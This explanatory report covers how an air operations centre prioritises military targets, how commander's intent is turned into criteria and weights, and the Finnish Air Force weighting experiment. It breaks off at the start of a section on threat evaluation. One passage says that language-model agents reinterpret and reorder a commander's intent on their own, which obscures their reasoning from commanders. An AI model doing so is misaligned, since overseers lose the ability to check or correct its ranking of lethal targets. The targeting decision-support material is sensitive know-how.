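# Automated prioritisation of military targets by threat and commander's intent in a joint force air component command

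## How an air component command sets target priorities

An air component command is the headquarters that plans and directs air operations for a joint force, which has units from more than one armed service. A joint force commander runs the whole campaign and divides the work among components, typically land, maritime, air and special operations, each under its own commander. The joint force air component commander (JFACC) directs the air effort. In the US system, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), a set of official summaries, the same officer normally leads the Air Force's own units in the theatre and directs whatever aircraft the services make available to the joint force. The equivalent post in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) is the Combined Force Air Component Commander.

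The commander works through an air operations centre. The U.S. Air Force manual for these centres, *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), organises the staff into five divisions: strategy; combat plans; combat operations; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; and air mobility. Liaison officers from the army, navy, marines, special forces and allies work alongside the staff and argue for their own commanders' needs.

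The edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* that the service replaced in May 2026 makes the air component responsible for dealing with approved targets, whichever component nominated them. An army commander might want supply routes cut while a naval commander wants coastal missiles destroyed, and both requests draw on the same aircraft, tankers, weapons and planning staff. Prioritisation means ranking candidate or approved targets by importance, and it determines whose request has to wait.

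### What makes a target important

In Air Force doctrine, a target matters only as far as it supports enemy capabilities or actions that the commander must affect to reach the objectives. The most dangerous or most valuable object therefore does not automatically come first. According to the service's targeting publication, "no potential target derives its importance merely because it exists", and the same sentence applies this even to a crucial part of an enemy system taken by itself. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the 2018 edition of US joint targeting doctrine, the joint force commander likewise sets priorities among targets according to the relative priorities of the objectives.

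A target's priority depends on the friendly plan as well as the threat it poses, which affects how a ranking tool should be judged. An air defence battery in a valley that no friendly aircraft will enter may be very dangerous and yet hardly matter. If the plan changes and the valley becomes the main route north, the battery moves up the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish between high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs in order to succeed, and high-payoff targets, whose loss would significantly help the friendly plan. Staff use the friendly plan to choose high-payoff targets from among the high-value ones.

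The objectives come with a statement of commander's intent, a short account of an operation's purpose and the outcome the commander wants. Subordinates use it to choose their actions, especially when their orders no longer fit the situation. The U.S. Air Force lists commander's intent first among the principles of mission command, its philosophy of letting subordinates make their own decisions within the commander's purpose.

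The commander's intent formally enters the targeting process in the first of the US joint targeting cycle's six phases, "Commander's Objectives, Targeting Guidance, and Intent". In that phase the joint force commander also issues targeting priorities, criteria for time-sensitive targets, the actions that forces may take, and any delegation of the authority to validate targets or approve the target list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call understanding this guidance the most important activity in joint targeting. The air component's strategy division then turns it into an air operations directive, which ranks operational and tactical objectives for a particular period between 24 hours and ten days ahead. The commander may revise the intent at any time, for instance when the operation enters a new phase. This guidance is written in prose, so a program that ranks targets would need it converted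 into criteria and weights.

### One target, from guidance to assessment

The joint targeting cycle produces and maintains the lists of targets. Alongside it, the air tasking cycle produces the air tasking order, which assigns missions to units, normally for a 24-hour period. Preparing one order takes 72 to 96 hours, so the U.S. Air Force expects a centre to be working on about five on any given day: at least one under assessment, one in execution, one in production, one in detailed planning and one at the stage of strategy and guidance. A priority list is therefore always a forecast of which targets will matter three days later.

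In this invented example, a joint force holds a river line, and reinforcements will land at a port behind it on day 12 of the campaign. The commander's first objective is to keep the port open. The second is to stop the enemy's northern corps from crossing the river before the reinforcements arrive. On day 4, a reconnaissance crew photographs a large supply depot behind that corps.

Target development comes first. Analysts start from the whole system that supplies the corps and work down through its components to the depot and its parts. They judge the depot's criticality, meaning how much it contributes to the system, and its vulnerability. One factor in criticality is what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call depth, the time between disrupting a target and seeing a measurable effect on what the system delivers. Suppose the corps carries three days of supplies. A strike on the depot on day 7 then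 produces a shortage on day 10, in time to matter. A strike on the same depot on day 10 produces a shortage on day 13, when the reinforcements are already ashore.

The analysts keep their findings in an electronic folder, and the depot joins a list of candidate targets once their work meets the required standard. If they think someone may have misidentified its function, or if civilians may also be using it, the joint force commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional in US practice because the agencies could not properly vet every candidate.

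During validation, a target validation board or similar body checks that a candidate target meets the commander's objectives and guidance, and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A candidate that passes goes onto the joint target list, or onto the restricted target list if some limit applies, such as a ban on a certain type of weapon. Protected places such as hospitals and embassies are not targets and go on a separate no-strike list. The U.S. Air Force treats validation as continuous until forces have dealt with the target or the staff have dropped it, because a target that passes on day 4 may no longer be valid on day 7.

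Each component then nominates targets from the validated lists for attack in a given period. Suppose the land component nominates 30 and ranks the depot second, while the maritime component nominates 15, special operations 5 and the air component itself 40. The Targeting Effects Team, a group in the combat plans division, merges the four lists. It works from the air operations directive, the joint force commander's decision on how to divide the air effort, the weather forecast, the latest intelligence and a list of targets left over from earlier days. The team must be able to trace every entry to a task and an objective. After it removes four duplicates, 86 targets remain, and the depot ranks 34th because most of the targets above it relate to the port. The land component may well object. Under the U.S. Air Force's manual, the chief of combat plans settles such disputes and approves the draft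 for submission.

The result is the draft joint integrated prioritized target list (the prioritised target list), which the joint force commander approves. The staff draw a cut line on the list where they expect resources for that planning period to run out. In the example, it falls after number 60. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the line as an estimate, so a target's position above or below it does not determine whether it will be attacked.

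A numbered list of priorities does not show the order in which forces should deal with targets, since they may have to deal with a less important one first to reach a more important one. Planners also cannot simply add up target values, because the value of one target can depend on the others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective and force the staff to find a different set with the same effect. If the corps can supply itself from either of two depots, for example, hitting only one achieves little. A program that scores each target separately will miss these dependencies unless its designers have accounted for them.

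Once targets are prioritised, specialists match capabilities to them, which may include jamming or a cyber operation as well as bombs. They estimate the likely effect and the risk to civilians. These estimates apply only to a particular pairing of capability and target under particular conditions, and they don't account for whether the aircraft will survive to reach the target. Another team then builds the master air attack plan, which fits aircraft, weapons and supporting missions together across the day. That team also reports which targets it could not cover. A third team uses the plan to write the air tasking order. Flying units receive the order, check details such as coordinates, and plan their own missions.

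Suppose aircraft strike the depot on day 7. Assessment begins with photographs, which might show by the next morning that most of the buildings have burnt out. That establishes the damage, but the objective was to stop a crossing. Nobody can tell before day 10 whether the corps is running short, and even then it may have halted for some other reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that effects may take days, weeks or months to show. If the strike has not worked, the staff can nominate the depot again or look for another way to achieve the objective. The delay is a problem for software too, because the outcome that would show whether the depot belonged at number 34 arrives late and is hard to separate from the effects of other events.

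### Targets that turn up too late for the plan

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which handles targets known in time for a tasking order. Dynamic targeting handles those that appear, or become important, too late for it. Planners can schedule a strike on a mobile target if they have enough warning, and a building can become an urgent target when a particular person walks into it. The U.S. Air Force therefore calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Planners may also combine the two by keeping a mission on call for a target they expect to find but cannot yet locate, so that the preparation is deliberate and the execution dynamic.

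The steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They involve much the same work as the six-phase cycle, but are completed within the current day and sometimes far faster. The combat operations division, which runs the order now in force, takes over from the planners. The same general standards of intelligence apply, though the staff may know less about the target when they act. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, so the target folder may contain little when time is short.

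Commanders make up some of the lost time by deciding priorities early. Only the joint force commander may designate targets as time-sensitive. These targets pose an imminent danger or offer a brief and valuable opportunity, and the commander accepts higher risk and is ready to pull aircraft and sensors away from other work to strike them. Most of the ranking is done before anyone has seen the target, so staff then mainly have to recognise that an object on the screen fits the description.

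On day 7, an hour before the strike on the depot, a drone crew spots a mobile missile launcher within range of the port. Protecting the port is the first objective, and the only suitable aircraft are already on their way to the depot, so the duty staff divert them. The depot goes back to the planners, but the order they are just starting to plan covers day 10, too late for a strike to affect the crossing, so the depot may now fall below the cut line. In dynamic targeting, prioritising a new target usually means giving something up, and a tool that ranks only new targets does not assess that loss.

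Under time pressure, staffs can lose sight of objectives and intent. The U.S. Air Force warns that this happens to people caught up in the daily routine, until execution turns into "blind target servicing". Outsiders have little material for checking how staffs guard against this, because distribution of the manual containing the detailed US procedures, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is restricted. The manual comes from ALSSA, which writes manuals for all the US services.

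### Where NATO differs, and which editions apply

The public doctrine texts date from different years. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced a new edition of the service's targeting publication on 1 May 2026. The new edition incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, so the joint text has evidently changed since 2018. It also adds requirements on reducing harm to civilians, clarifies how targets pass through the six stages of the air tasking cycle, and reinforces that dynamic targeting is a process and not a type of mission. The outline of the system therefore seems to have survived, but exact definitions are best taken from the current text.

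Edition C of NATO's air doctrine dates from February 2026. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, Edition B, dates from 2021, and the alliance may since have replaced it. NATO and the United States both divide the air tasking cycle into six phases, with slightly different names. More significant differences appear in the reservations that the United States attached to the targeting doctrine.

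NATO and the US define a target differently. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability to create an effect, including an effect on attitudes and behaviour. The US definition requires that the entity perform a function for the adversary. If a ranking tool built for one definition is used under the other, it may have to rank targets that its designers never considered.

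NATO and the United States may also differ on who builds the target list. The United States recommended that NATO adopt the American process, in which the air operations centre drafts the list, the joint force commander approves it and the centre then plans from it. This suggests that another headquarters may draft the list in NATO, so a tool designed for an American centre might belong elsewhere in an allied operation. The NATO text also calls for a gender adviser to review targets before validation, which the United States does not accept, and it leaves vetting to individual nations. The two sides also disagree on some points of law, including what to presume when it is unclear whether a civilian object is being used for a military purpose.

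### Six acts that public debate runs together

In news reports about software, "choosing targets" could mean any of six tasks. In US practice, different people do these tasks, and one can go wrong without the others.

| Act | Question | Who normally answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Is something there? | Sensor operators and intelligence staff |
| Identifying | What is it, and what does it do for the enemy? | Intelligence analysts |
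| Validating | Does attacking it serve the objectives, and do the law and the rules of engagement allow it? | The joint force commander or a delegate, usually through a board |
| Prioritising | Which targets come first? | The Targeting Effects Team drafts the order; the joint force commander approves it |
| Matching a weapon | Which capability would produce the effect, and at what risk? | Weapons specialists and the attack-planning team |
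| Authorising | May this attack go ahead? | The joint force commander for planned missions; the President or Secretary of Defense for some sensitive targets |

Prioritising is the fourth step, so errors from the first three carry into it. If an analyst has mistaken a grain store for the supply depot, even a flawless ranking will put the grain store at number 34. The error will be harder to see there than it was in the target folder, because a number in a list looks like the product of careful work. A high rank also does not authorise a strike. The top target may still need approval from a national leader, and a crew that arrives to find civilians at the site faces a legal question that a score cannot settle.

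Validation and prioritisation are harder to separate in a crisis. When a joint force commander designates a time-sensitive target, that one decision both validates the target and puts it near the front of the queue. In routine operations, the U.S. Air Force has the air component commander pass authority for the planned missions to the crews who fly them, so the order is approved hours before the final decision to release a weapon, and many miles away from it. Distinguishing these steps still matters because a tool that reorders targets already validated by people carries a different risk from one that proposes new targets, even if both show the user the same kind of list.

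### Where software could enter

Planners already use software throughout this process. Under the U.S. Air Force's manual, they build the attack plan in one application and pass it to another, which produces the order. Both applications rely on databases of targets and friendly forces. These programs store, format and transmit information, while the Targeting Effects Team ranks the targets. A newer proposal is for software to help with the ranking.

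The Air Force maps command-and-control decisions in its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. Colonel Jonathan Zall led the model's development from 2022 as part of the Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons through a shared network. According to *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, an article on the defence news site DefenseScoop, the model divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each consisting of a specific decision and the information needed to make it. The subfunctions fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. The Air Force has concentrated its experiments on the 13 subfunctions in battle management.

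Each function feeds the next. "Perceive actionable entity" determines whether an object of interest should become a target. "Match effectors" selects the best available weapon system for it, and "generate battle courses of action" works out the steps of the operation. *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort*, published by AFCEA, an association of military communications and electronics professionals, lists "apply priorities" as another of the 13 functions. Ranking targets is thus separate from deciding whether something is a target, much as in the table above. The Air Force hopes eventually to have a small, separate program for each function. Zall describes the aim as a team in which machines do most of the computation and people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions.

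One advantage of dividing the work this way is that a buyer could in principle test or reject the ranking program without touching the others. But the 13 functions describe decisions during an operation, so "apply priorities" looks closer to the duty staff's choice between launcher and depot than to the merging of 90 nominations three days ahead. Software could help with either task, but the planners have hours, a written directive and liaison officers who will challenge a strange result, while the duty staff may have minutes and nobody to argue with. Evidence that a tool works in one setting is therefore only weak evidence that it works in the other.

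Zall presents the model as a theory about how decisions divide, and as something to experiment with. Zall told DefenseScoop that the experiments had shown the approach to be technically feasible, but was unsure that it had yet completely transformed the Air Force's modernisation effort. For the function called "apply priorities", feasibility still depends on somebody having stated the priorities in a form a program can apply.

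## Turning a commander's intent into criteria and weights

For software to apply a commander's priorities, someone has to turn the written intent into objectives, measurable criteria, weights and fixed limits. Whoever does this decides much of the ranking, often before anyone has detected the targets.

An intent statement can cover method as well as purpose and outcome. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how commanders might direct robots, quotes an Australian definition that includes all three. Constraints, limitations, assumptions and resources often accompany the statement. It is still short, so subordinates fill its gaps from their training and their knowledge of the commander. Somebody has to fill those gaps explicitly for a ranking program.

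### From a paragraph of prose to a set of criteria

Suppose the commander in the river-line example writes, "Keep the port working until the reinforcements are ashore on day 12. Stop the northern corps from crossing the river before then. Save long-range missiles for the fighting after the landing. Attack nothing within 20 kilometres of the border with the neutral state to the east."

The staff first sort the sentences by type. Two are objectives, one is a request for economy and one is a prohibition. The staff then work down from each objective to things an air force could affect. For this, Leedom and Eggleston (2005), in *The Simulation of Sensemaking and Knowledge Management*, used Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, a framework with purposes at the top, physical objects at the bottom and the functions that connect them in between. Here, keeping the port working depends on ships being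 able to dock, which depends on the enemy not hitting the harbour, so the staff look at the missile launchers within range of it.

Leedom and Eggleston, who were building a simulation of a targeting staff for the US Air Force, doubted that targeting decisions could be reduced to a "simple set of attrition equations or mathematical algorithms". The decisions also depend on political, economic and social effects, which take the commander's and staff's expertise to interpret. This objection applies to any weighted ranking, but it is less serious if the staff use the ranking only as a first draft to debate.

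Next, the staff need a measure for each objective. For the port, they might use the days of closure that a successful strike would probably prevent; for the crossing, the hours of delay to the corps; and for economy, the number of long-range missiles a strike would need. The choice of measure affects the ranking. If the staff count ships unloaded instead of days of closure, a launcher that threatens the only berth for large ships moves up the list.

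Ordinary military words also prove vague when someone has to code them. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) describes CADET, a US Army planning tool whose development began in 1996. A human planner set the main goals, and the software expanded them into a detailed schedule. When users asked for two attacks to start at the same time, they usually meant that both units should first meet the enemy at the same time, and cared much less about when each set off. The developers also had to write some purposes into the tasks, because a supporting attack, for instance, can succeed without defeating anybody as long as the main attack succeeds.

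Criteria can also overlap. If the staff add a general threat score as a fourth criterion, they count the mobile launcher's danger to the port twice, once in that score and again under port protection. The launcher then ranks higher than the commander's priorities justify, and a reader cannot tell why from the final list.

### Limits that no score can outweigh

A weighted score lets a strong result on one criterion make up for a weak result on another. That suits port protection and delay to the crossing, because the commander would give up some of one for enough of the other. But if no gain on the river would justify bringing the neutral state into the war, the border shouldn't be a weighted criterion, and the program should exclude everything inside the 20 kilometres from the ranking before it calculates any scores.

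Maathuis and Ambtman give an example of the alternative in their 2025 conference paper, *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*. Their model compares courses of action, or candidate plans, on simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality. Proportionality concerns the balance between an attack's military advantage and its harm to civilians. The model multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

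In an invented example, all six criteria have equal weights. Plan X scores 0.9 on the first five and 0.1 on proportionality, while Plan Y scores 0.7 on everything. Plan X wins by 0.77 to 0.70. The staff could put Plan Y ahead by raising the weight on proportionality to 0.3 and dividing the rest equally among the other five criteria. A plan would then need a larger advantage on those five to offset a given shortfall in proportionality, but it could still do so. For example, a Plan Z that scored 0.3 on proportionality and 0.9 elsewhere would beat Plan Y by 0.72 to 0.70.

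Proportionality can still be a sensible criterion for comparing plans that have passed a legal review, since one lawful plan may harm far fewer civilians than another. But the review must come first, and it must be able to exclude a plan whatever its other scores.

Too many limits can also cause trouble. If the staff turn "save long-range missiles" into a cap of 20, the program will rule out a 21st missile even when it would save the port, which is probably not what the commander meant. The staff can treat a sentence of guidance as a criterion if some gain elsewhere would justify breaking it, and as a limit if no gain would. If the commander wants to be asked first, the program should refer the target to the commander. Users should be able to see what the limits have removed, because a badly set limit would otherwise hide targets from them.

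### Asking a commander for weights

The commander still has to decide how much each remaining criterion counts. The simplest method is direct weighting, in which the commander divides 100 points among the criteria. This is quick, but it can lead the commander to weight port protection by how important the port is. The weight should also depend on the differences in how much striking each available target would help protect the port. If every strike on the list would protect it equally well, port protection cannot help to rank them, however much the port matters.

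Swing weighting is based on those differences. The commander imagines a target with the worst available result on every criterion, then chooses which criterion to raise first from worst to best. That improvement gets 100 points, and the commander rates the others against it. If the port gets 100 points, the crossing 60 and missile economy 40, dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

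Suppose engineers open a second pier, and the most closure that any strike could prevent at the port falls from ten days to five. If each day is worth the same, preventing all five is worth 50 points instead of 100. The weights become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so the crossing now has the largest weight although the commander's intent has not changed. A tool that rescales its criteria to fit each day's targets but keeps the old weights will therefore misrepresent that intent.

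A method called SMARTER asks only for the order of importance. With three criteria, the weights must add to 1, and each must be at least as large as the next. The extreme cases are (1, 0, 0), where only the first criterion counts; (1/2, 1/2, 0), where the first two count equally; and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where all three do. Every set of weights that fits the order lies inside the triangle with those corners. SMARTER takes the centre of the triangle, which is the average of the corners:

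- First: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 11/18, or 0.61
- Second: (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 5/18, or 0.28
- Third: (0 + 0 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 1/9, or 0.11

Commanders who rank the criteria in the same order get these same weights, whether they consider the first criterion slightly or far more important than the second. In SMART, an older related method, the commander also indicates the size of these differences by giving the least important criterion 10 points and scoring the others upwards from there, with no upper limit.

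In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the commander compares criteria two at a time. The commander might call the port three times as important as the crossing and five times as important as missile economy, and the crossing twice as important as missile economy. These ratios go into a table *A*, where each entry gives the importance of one criterion relative to another. As *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) explains, the weights are the table's principal eigenvector, scaled to add to one. That is, the weights *w* satisfy *Aw* = *λw* for the largest possible *λ*. In this example, they are 0.65 for the port, 0.23 for the crossing and 0.12 for missile economy.

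Those answers are slightly inconsistent, since three times two is six and the commander said five. AHP measures this with a consistency ratio, which compares the inconsistency with that of random answers. Users conventionally accept a ratio of up to 0.1, and this one is about 0.003. If the commander had rated the port three times as important as the crossing, the crossing three times as important as missile economy, and the port only equal to missile economy, the ratio would be about 0.5 and the staff should ask again.

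A low ratio shows that the answers are consistent with each other, but not that they express anybody's intent. The system in *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* calculates its comparisons from statistical distances between datasets, so they are consistent by design even though they involve no expert judgement.

AHP can also combine several people's answers by taking their geometric mean, but in a headquarters that may hide a dispute. If an army liaison officer rates the crossing four times as important as the port and a naval officer says the reverse, the mean is 1, so the program treats the two objectives as equally important, which neither officer believes. The commander ought to settle that disagreement in person.

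### How often people misread intent

Subordinates don't always follow even a well-written statement of intent, although weights look crude beside one. *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shattuck and Woods in the 1990s, which found army company commanders failing to follow their battalion commander's intent.

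The research involved four active-duty US battalions. Each battalion commander had a week to turn a brigade order into a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The study then introduced two unexpected situations on paper. In one, the enemy had blocked the company's task, but the battalion could still achieve its larger aim. In the other, the company had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders recorded what they would expect their subordinates to do.

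The company commanders made 32 decisions. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53 percent, matched their intent. Three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misunderstood the situation. Another three differed substantially from the intent, but the battalion commander accepted them as roughly the right thinking. Without those six, the figure falls to 11 out of 32, or 34 percent. The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better.

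Those who got it wrong generally did not refer to the intent statement. Some disagreed with their superior about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay". They had already briefed their plans back, which is the usual safeguard against misunderstanding. So a correct back-brief evidently does not guarantee a correct decision once the plan fails. The study is small, old and about ground combat, but it gives some idea of the human performance a weighting scheme has to compete with.

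### The Finnish Air Force experiment

Virtanen and colleagues propose sending weights down the chain of command with the commander's written intent. They tried this with the Finnish Air Force, on operations to intercept enemy aircraft before they could attack. The intent can be misread at each step down the Finnish chain of command. The commander states it, the air operations centre develops possible courses of action, a control and reporting centre chooses one and adds detail, and fighter squadrons carry it out.

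The researchers built their model in advance, starting with ten possible objectives from a literature review. They used interviews with two air commanders and a group of experts to cut these to three: lose few aircraft, destroy enemy aircraft, and use few missiles. They generated 2,041 courses of action by varying the distances at which friendly aircraft would fire and turn away from the enemy, and the spacing between those aircraft. Five experts, each with more than ten years in air warfare, wrote rules that ranked all 2,041 on each criterion, and the researchers converted the ranks linearly into scores.

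The two commanders then read two scenarios, wrote an intent statement for each, and weighted the criteria using five methods. Commander B's weights for the first operation varied considerably with the method.

| Method | Survival of own aircraft | Saving missiles | Destroying enemy aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMARTER | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Direct | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Swing | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
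| SMART | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| AHP | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Commander B gave survival a weight from 0.44 to 0.79 for the same operation, depending on the weighting method. Virtanen and colleagues suspect that Commander B may have misapplied SMART and AHP. SMART's open-ended scale could also have contributed, since scores of 10, 30 and 150 points would be enough to produce those weights. Both commanders found SMARTER the easiest method but preferred direct and swing weighting for expressing their intent, and they considered AHP impractical.

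All five methods gave the criteria the same order for each commander in each operation, which was enough to keep the choice of course of action fairly stable. In Commander B's second operation, the example printed in full, every method produced the same first choice and the same five courses of action in the top five.

Staff officers who routinely did such planning then prepared plans for both operations. One group had only the written intent, while another also had the weights and the model. Experienced fighter controllers and flight leaders flew the plans in a simulator, with four flights of four aircraft facing an enemy force 50% larger. Afterwards the commanders compared recordings of the results without knowing which method had produced which plan. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the operation had followed their intent. In the table, the first figure is for standard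 planning and the second is for planning with weights.

| Commander and operation | Rating | Own aircraft lost | Enemy aircraft destroyed | Missiles fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operation 1 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 24 | 13 / 28 |
| A, operation 2 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 0 | 24 / 12 | 36 / 18 |
| B, operation 1 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 21 / 12 | 38 / 18 |
| B, operation 2 | 2 / 5 | 1 / 0 | 7 / 12 | 18 / 18 |

All four ratings rose. Across the four cases, the friendly side fired 82 missiles with the weighted plans and 105 with the standard ones, and lost one aircraft instead of eight. It destroyed 60 enemy aircraft in total with each set of plans, but in two of the four cases it destroyed fewer with the weighted plan.

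Those two cases are less damaging than they look, because in both the commander had ranked destroying enemy aircraft last, behind saving missiles. The weighted plan used no more than half as many missiles and destroyed fewer aircraft. In operation 1, Commander A had ranked destroying aircraft ahead of saving missiles, and the weighted plan fired more missiles and destroyed three times as many aircraft. The results therefore moved in the direction the commanders had asked for, which is better evidence for the method than the totals are.

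Commander B ranked destroying enemy aircraft last by every method in both operations, yet stressed kills and own losses when judging whether the results matched the intent. The weights may have left out something the commander cared about, or the commander's view may have changed on seeing what happened. An air component could face the same problem with any set of weights it collects before an operation.

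The experiment also favoured the weighted plans in some ways. The commanders had helped to choose the three criteria, and the results they saw included counts of the same three things. Different officers prepared the two sets of plans, so some of the difference in scores may be due to the officers. Each plan had one set of simulated results, and luck affects air combat. The scores were based on ranks, so they treat the gap between the first and second plans as equal to the gap between the 1,000th and 1,001st. Virtanen and colleagues call the test exploratory and do not claim it shows that the method would work generally.

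The experiment also tested the choice between plans, each of which succeeds or fails as a whole, and the staff needed only one good plan. A prioritised target list might have 86 entries and a cut line after number 60, and a modest change of weights could move several targets across that line even if the top five stayed the same. An air component also has more than three objectives. With ten criteria, AHP would require 45 comparisons from a commander who may have only a few minutes. The experiment reasonably supports attaching weights to a written intent, but it cannot show that doing so would produce a good target list.

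### Having software read the intent

Software might do some of the extensive staff work needed to convert intent. Hieb and Schade (2007) observed that researchers had no well-established way to model command intent. They supported a Battle Management Language, a formal language for writing orders that computers could process and that would still express a commander's goals. In the Australian Army paper *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone (2026) found that no such language yet served both people and machines.

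*How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets commanders write their intent in free text. The tool extracts the relevant information, shows the commander a visual summary, and builds a measure that a computer can use to compare courses of action. Platoon commanders from the 11th Airmobile Brigade who tried it were pleasantly surprised by how much of their intent it captured, and they liked being able to check its interpretation. Their reaction is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, and a platoon commander's intent covers far less than an air component commander's. The summary seems the most useful part, because it lets a commander correct a misreading before anyone plans with it.

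*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using text analysis to extract the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks from written orders. Even a perfect analysis would miss some tasks, because commanders infer them by their own judgement and they never appear in the order. The design requires more precision at this stage than at any other, since a mistake here makes every later plan more likely to be flawed.

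Large language models have revived the idea that nobody needs to write the numbers by hand. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), on coordinating groups of artificial agents, argues that language captures concepts directly, while a numerical objective has to translate them. It gives the example that robots "should work together efficiently without collisions". The language model still turns that sentence into code that calculates a score, so somebody has to decide whether avoiding collisions is a limit or a penalty to weigh against speed. If the user doesn't specify which, the choice will depend on how the model translates the sentence.

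Civilian planners have had difficulty with both approaches. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) notes that turning nuanced expert advice into a precise numerical objective can take considerable effort and expertise. It also warns that optimising only for preferences stated in words can distort the underlying task. In an air component, a model that follows one vivid sentence too closely might rank targets in a way that fits the sentence but serves the campaign's objectives badly.

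Values stated in words can change a language model's priorities. In a demonstration from *ALIGN* (2025), a model must choose whether to first treat an injured thief or the less seriously injured person who tried to stop the thief. It chooses the thief because of the injuries, but switches to the other patient when instructed to favour moral desert. This shows that the model responds to the instruction, but not that it gives moral desert the weight the user intended.

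*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and uses language models for the whole AHP procedure, including the pairwise judgements. The resulting weights and consistency check look the same whether a commander or a model made the judgements. A buyer therefore needs a record of who or what made each one. Virtanen and colleagues expect some of this work to be automated, but hold that commanders and planners must make the final choice of weights.

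Freestone objects to any use of prose to command machines, because words have several meanings and commanders leave much of their intent unsaid, such as the wish to avoid casualties. A reader, whether human or machine, has to know this intent already or find it in the context. Freestone advises armies to keep language models to low-stakes work such as summarising and translating. The stronger claim that natural language is too imprecise for machines to act on no longer holds, since software agents now complete long tasks from written instructions. But those agents fill gaps in their instructions with general knowledge, which may not include a particular commander's unstated priorities.

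The risk grows when an agent keeps revising its own tasks. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) points out that agents built on language models reinterpret the commander's intent as they break an instruction into smaller goals and reorder them when circumstances change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that a tester cannot tell from the new order whether the system has responded to new intelligence or misread the intent. Each reordering also gives subordinate units new tasks, so the uncertainty spreads down the chain of command.

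Explicit weights would help the commander work out why the ranking of targets has changed. If the software stores the weights separately and only a named officer can change them, a new ranking with unchanged weights must come from new facts, new scores or a fault. A model that takes in intent and intelligence together and produces a list does not let the commander narrow down the cause in this way.

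### What weights leave out

A weight records how much something matters but not why. Suppose the reinforcements are diverted to a harbour further south. Staff officers who know that the port mattered only because of the landing will stop protecting it, but a program with a weight of 0.50 on the port will keep sending aircraft there until somebody changes the number. Commanders write intent statements for situations like this, which is a good reason to keep the prose attached to the weights, as the Finnish planners did.

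Weights also account poorly for the order of strikes. The weight on delaying the crossing is the same whether or not aircraft have already hit the corps's other depot, so the designers must build that dependence into the scores or into a separate planning step. Timing causes a similar problem, because a shortage that begins after the reinforcements have landed gets the same score as an earlier one if both cause the same hours of delay.

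A constant weight also assumes that each extra unit of a benefit is worth as much as the last. If a strike saves the landing by preventing one day of port closure, preventing nine more days may add nothing. The Finnish experts accepted linear scores for air combat, but an air component would need to check that assumption for each criterion.

Political limits often reach the staff by telephone, and they may be temporary or deliberately vague. A government might want no attacks near a certain city during talks there, but not want to say so in writing. The staff can act on such guidance at once, but before the software can apply it, somebody has to decide what "near" means and enter a boundary, then remember to delete it when the talks end.

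Commanders also change their minds, sometimes because of the ranking itself. Leedom and Eggleston describe military planning as a type of problem that people do not fully understand until they have worked out a solution. A commander who sees the depot at number 34 may realise that the crossing worries them more than they had said. That is a legitimate reason to revise the weights, but it can be hard to distinguish from adjusting them until a favourite target comes out on top. A dated record of each change, including who made it and why, would let a reviewer judge which had happened.

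## Estimating how great a threat a detected object poses

Many ranking tools start with threat evaluation, which gives each object a threat score, an estimate of how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Researchers developed most of the methods for air defence, where the crew of a ship or missile battery has to decide which of several approaching aircraft to deal with first. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes threat evaluation as working out whether an object intends to harm the defending forces or their interests, and ranking such objects by the threat they pose.

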